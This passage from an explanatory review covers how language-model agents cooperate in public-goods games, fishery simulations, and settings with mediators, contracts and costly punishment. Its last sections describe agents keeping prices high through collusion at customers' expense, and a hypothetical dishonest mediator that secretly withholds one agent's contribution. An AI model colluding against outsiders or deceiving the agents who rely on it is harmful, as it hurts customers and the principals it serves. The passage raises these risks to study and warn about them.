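Agents that stop contributing in retaliation also hurt members that did nothing wrong, so a group may prefer to punish only the offender. The punisher usually has to give something up to do this. In the sanctioning groups that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. If all seven agents are in such a group, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains slightly more than 15. The others must spend 6 tokens between them to cancel that gain. Each would rather leave the expense to the rest, so agents can withhold punishment just as they can withhold contributions.

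In the human experiment that the researchers based their game on, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the language models rewarded more than they punished. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than people did, but punished only about once for every 17 rewards. Its cooperation didn't depend on frequent punishment, though the threat of punishment may still have deterred low contributions.

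When models do punish, they may punish the more cooperative agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added costly punishment to a contribution game and found no increase in cooperation for models of any size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge doesn't explain this pattern, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. The models with the strongest pattern already showed it in the first round.

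*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies norms in a fishery whose stock regrows. Agents choose how hard to fish, consume a fixed amount each round and starve if they run out. They can pay to punish one another, see how others have fared, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. Nobody tells them how their choices translate into payoffs.

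The researchers first simulated ten agents that followed fixed rules. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed and the stock ran down faster. They then used language models in runs of up to 50 rounds, and measured how long a group lasted before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Groups with neither voting nor information about others' results lasted 16 rounds on average, groups with only the information lasted 18, and groups with only voting lasted 27.

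Voting alone worked especially well for groups that began with selfish norms, which lasted 38 rounds. When such agents could see others' results, they sometimes imitated whoever had recently caught the most. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other models. The language models could punish in all of these comparisons, so the results show the value of a shared rule but not of punishment itself. The evidence for punishment comes from the simpler agents.

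### Mediators that advise or promise

A mediator can also influence agents without acting for them. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe weaker forms that recommend actions, promise payments or control what agents know. They model the choice of which agent to deploy as a game between the agents' owners and apply these forms of mediation to it.

Recommendations are enough if the agents' only problem is not knowing what the others will do. In the earlier disaster game, where two of four agents must contribute to prevent the disaster, a mediator could pick two at random and tell each agent privately whether to contribute. An agent that ignored a request to contribute would save 1 but lose the 2 that safety is worth to it. Random selection also shares the burden fairly over time. In the one-round contribution game, however, an agent would ignore a recommendation to contribute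 and keep its unit.

A mediator can move agents to an efficient outcome by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose a mediator in the earlier stag hunt promises 2.5 to any agent that contributes alone. That agent would end with 3.5 instead of 1, which is more than the 3 it gets if neither contributes, so contributing becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both contribute, and the mediator pays nothing. This works only because mutual contribution was already an equilibrium; otherwise the mediator would have to pay an actual subsidy.

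### Who enforces the agreement and who bears the cost

All of these remedies except private recommendations need some record of who did what, and reputation and contracts also need lasting identities. A code host can't look up the record of a crawler that hides behind many addresses, or collect a payment from it. An agent that can return under a new name can also escape a bad reputation. A service can respond by distrusting all newcomers, but this also penalises honest ones.

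Agents that delegate must trust the mediator. In the benchmark, the agents knew the mediator's whole plan, and software carried it out. In the three-agent game, a dishonest mediator could contribute A's and B's units but secretly leave C's with C. C would then get 2, while A and B would get 1 each, no more than they would get without any cooperation.

Even an honest mediator can make someone worse off. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners choose agents to bargain for them, and one owner can add a tool that looks up market prices. When the platform bans the tool, the owners' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the owner who would have used it falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that nobody ends up worse off, or penalizing large individual losses. They acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation and harm outsiders,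 such as the tool's maker.

Contracts can divide the gains very unequally. In the benchmark's contribution game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions, so a few bad deals may explain why it was so low. In the tile game, agents could also agree to share the points they earned for finishing. On boards where only one of them needed help, 39 per cent of games ended with points going in only one direction. Some of these transfers may have fairly compensated the helper, but these boards also had the most unequal results.

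*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and warns that very frequent negotiation could compound the advantage. A user with a weak assistant might therefore do better under a standard contract that treats everyone alike.

The same mechanisms can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders. In the earlier pricing example, a seller that undercuts the other gains 0.25 once, then loses 0.375 in every later round if prices stay low. The threat of that loss keeps both sellers at the high price, at their customers' expense, if their discount factor is at least 0.4.

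Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion, and one of their own games, the traveller's dilemma, illustrates it. They describe the players as two sellers choosing prices, although the models saw only numbers. After selection, the models reached the top price under repetition, mediation and contracts, and the benchmark scored this as full cooperation. If the benchmark had also counted the customers' payoffs, the same behaviour could have scored as a loss.
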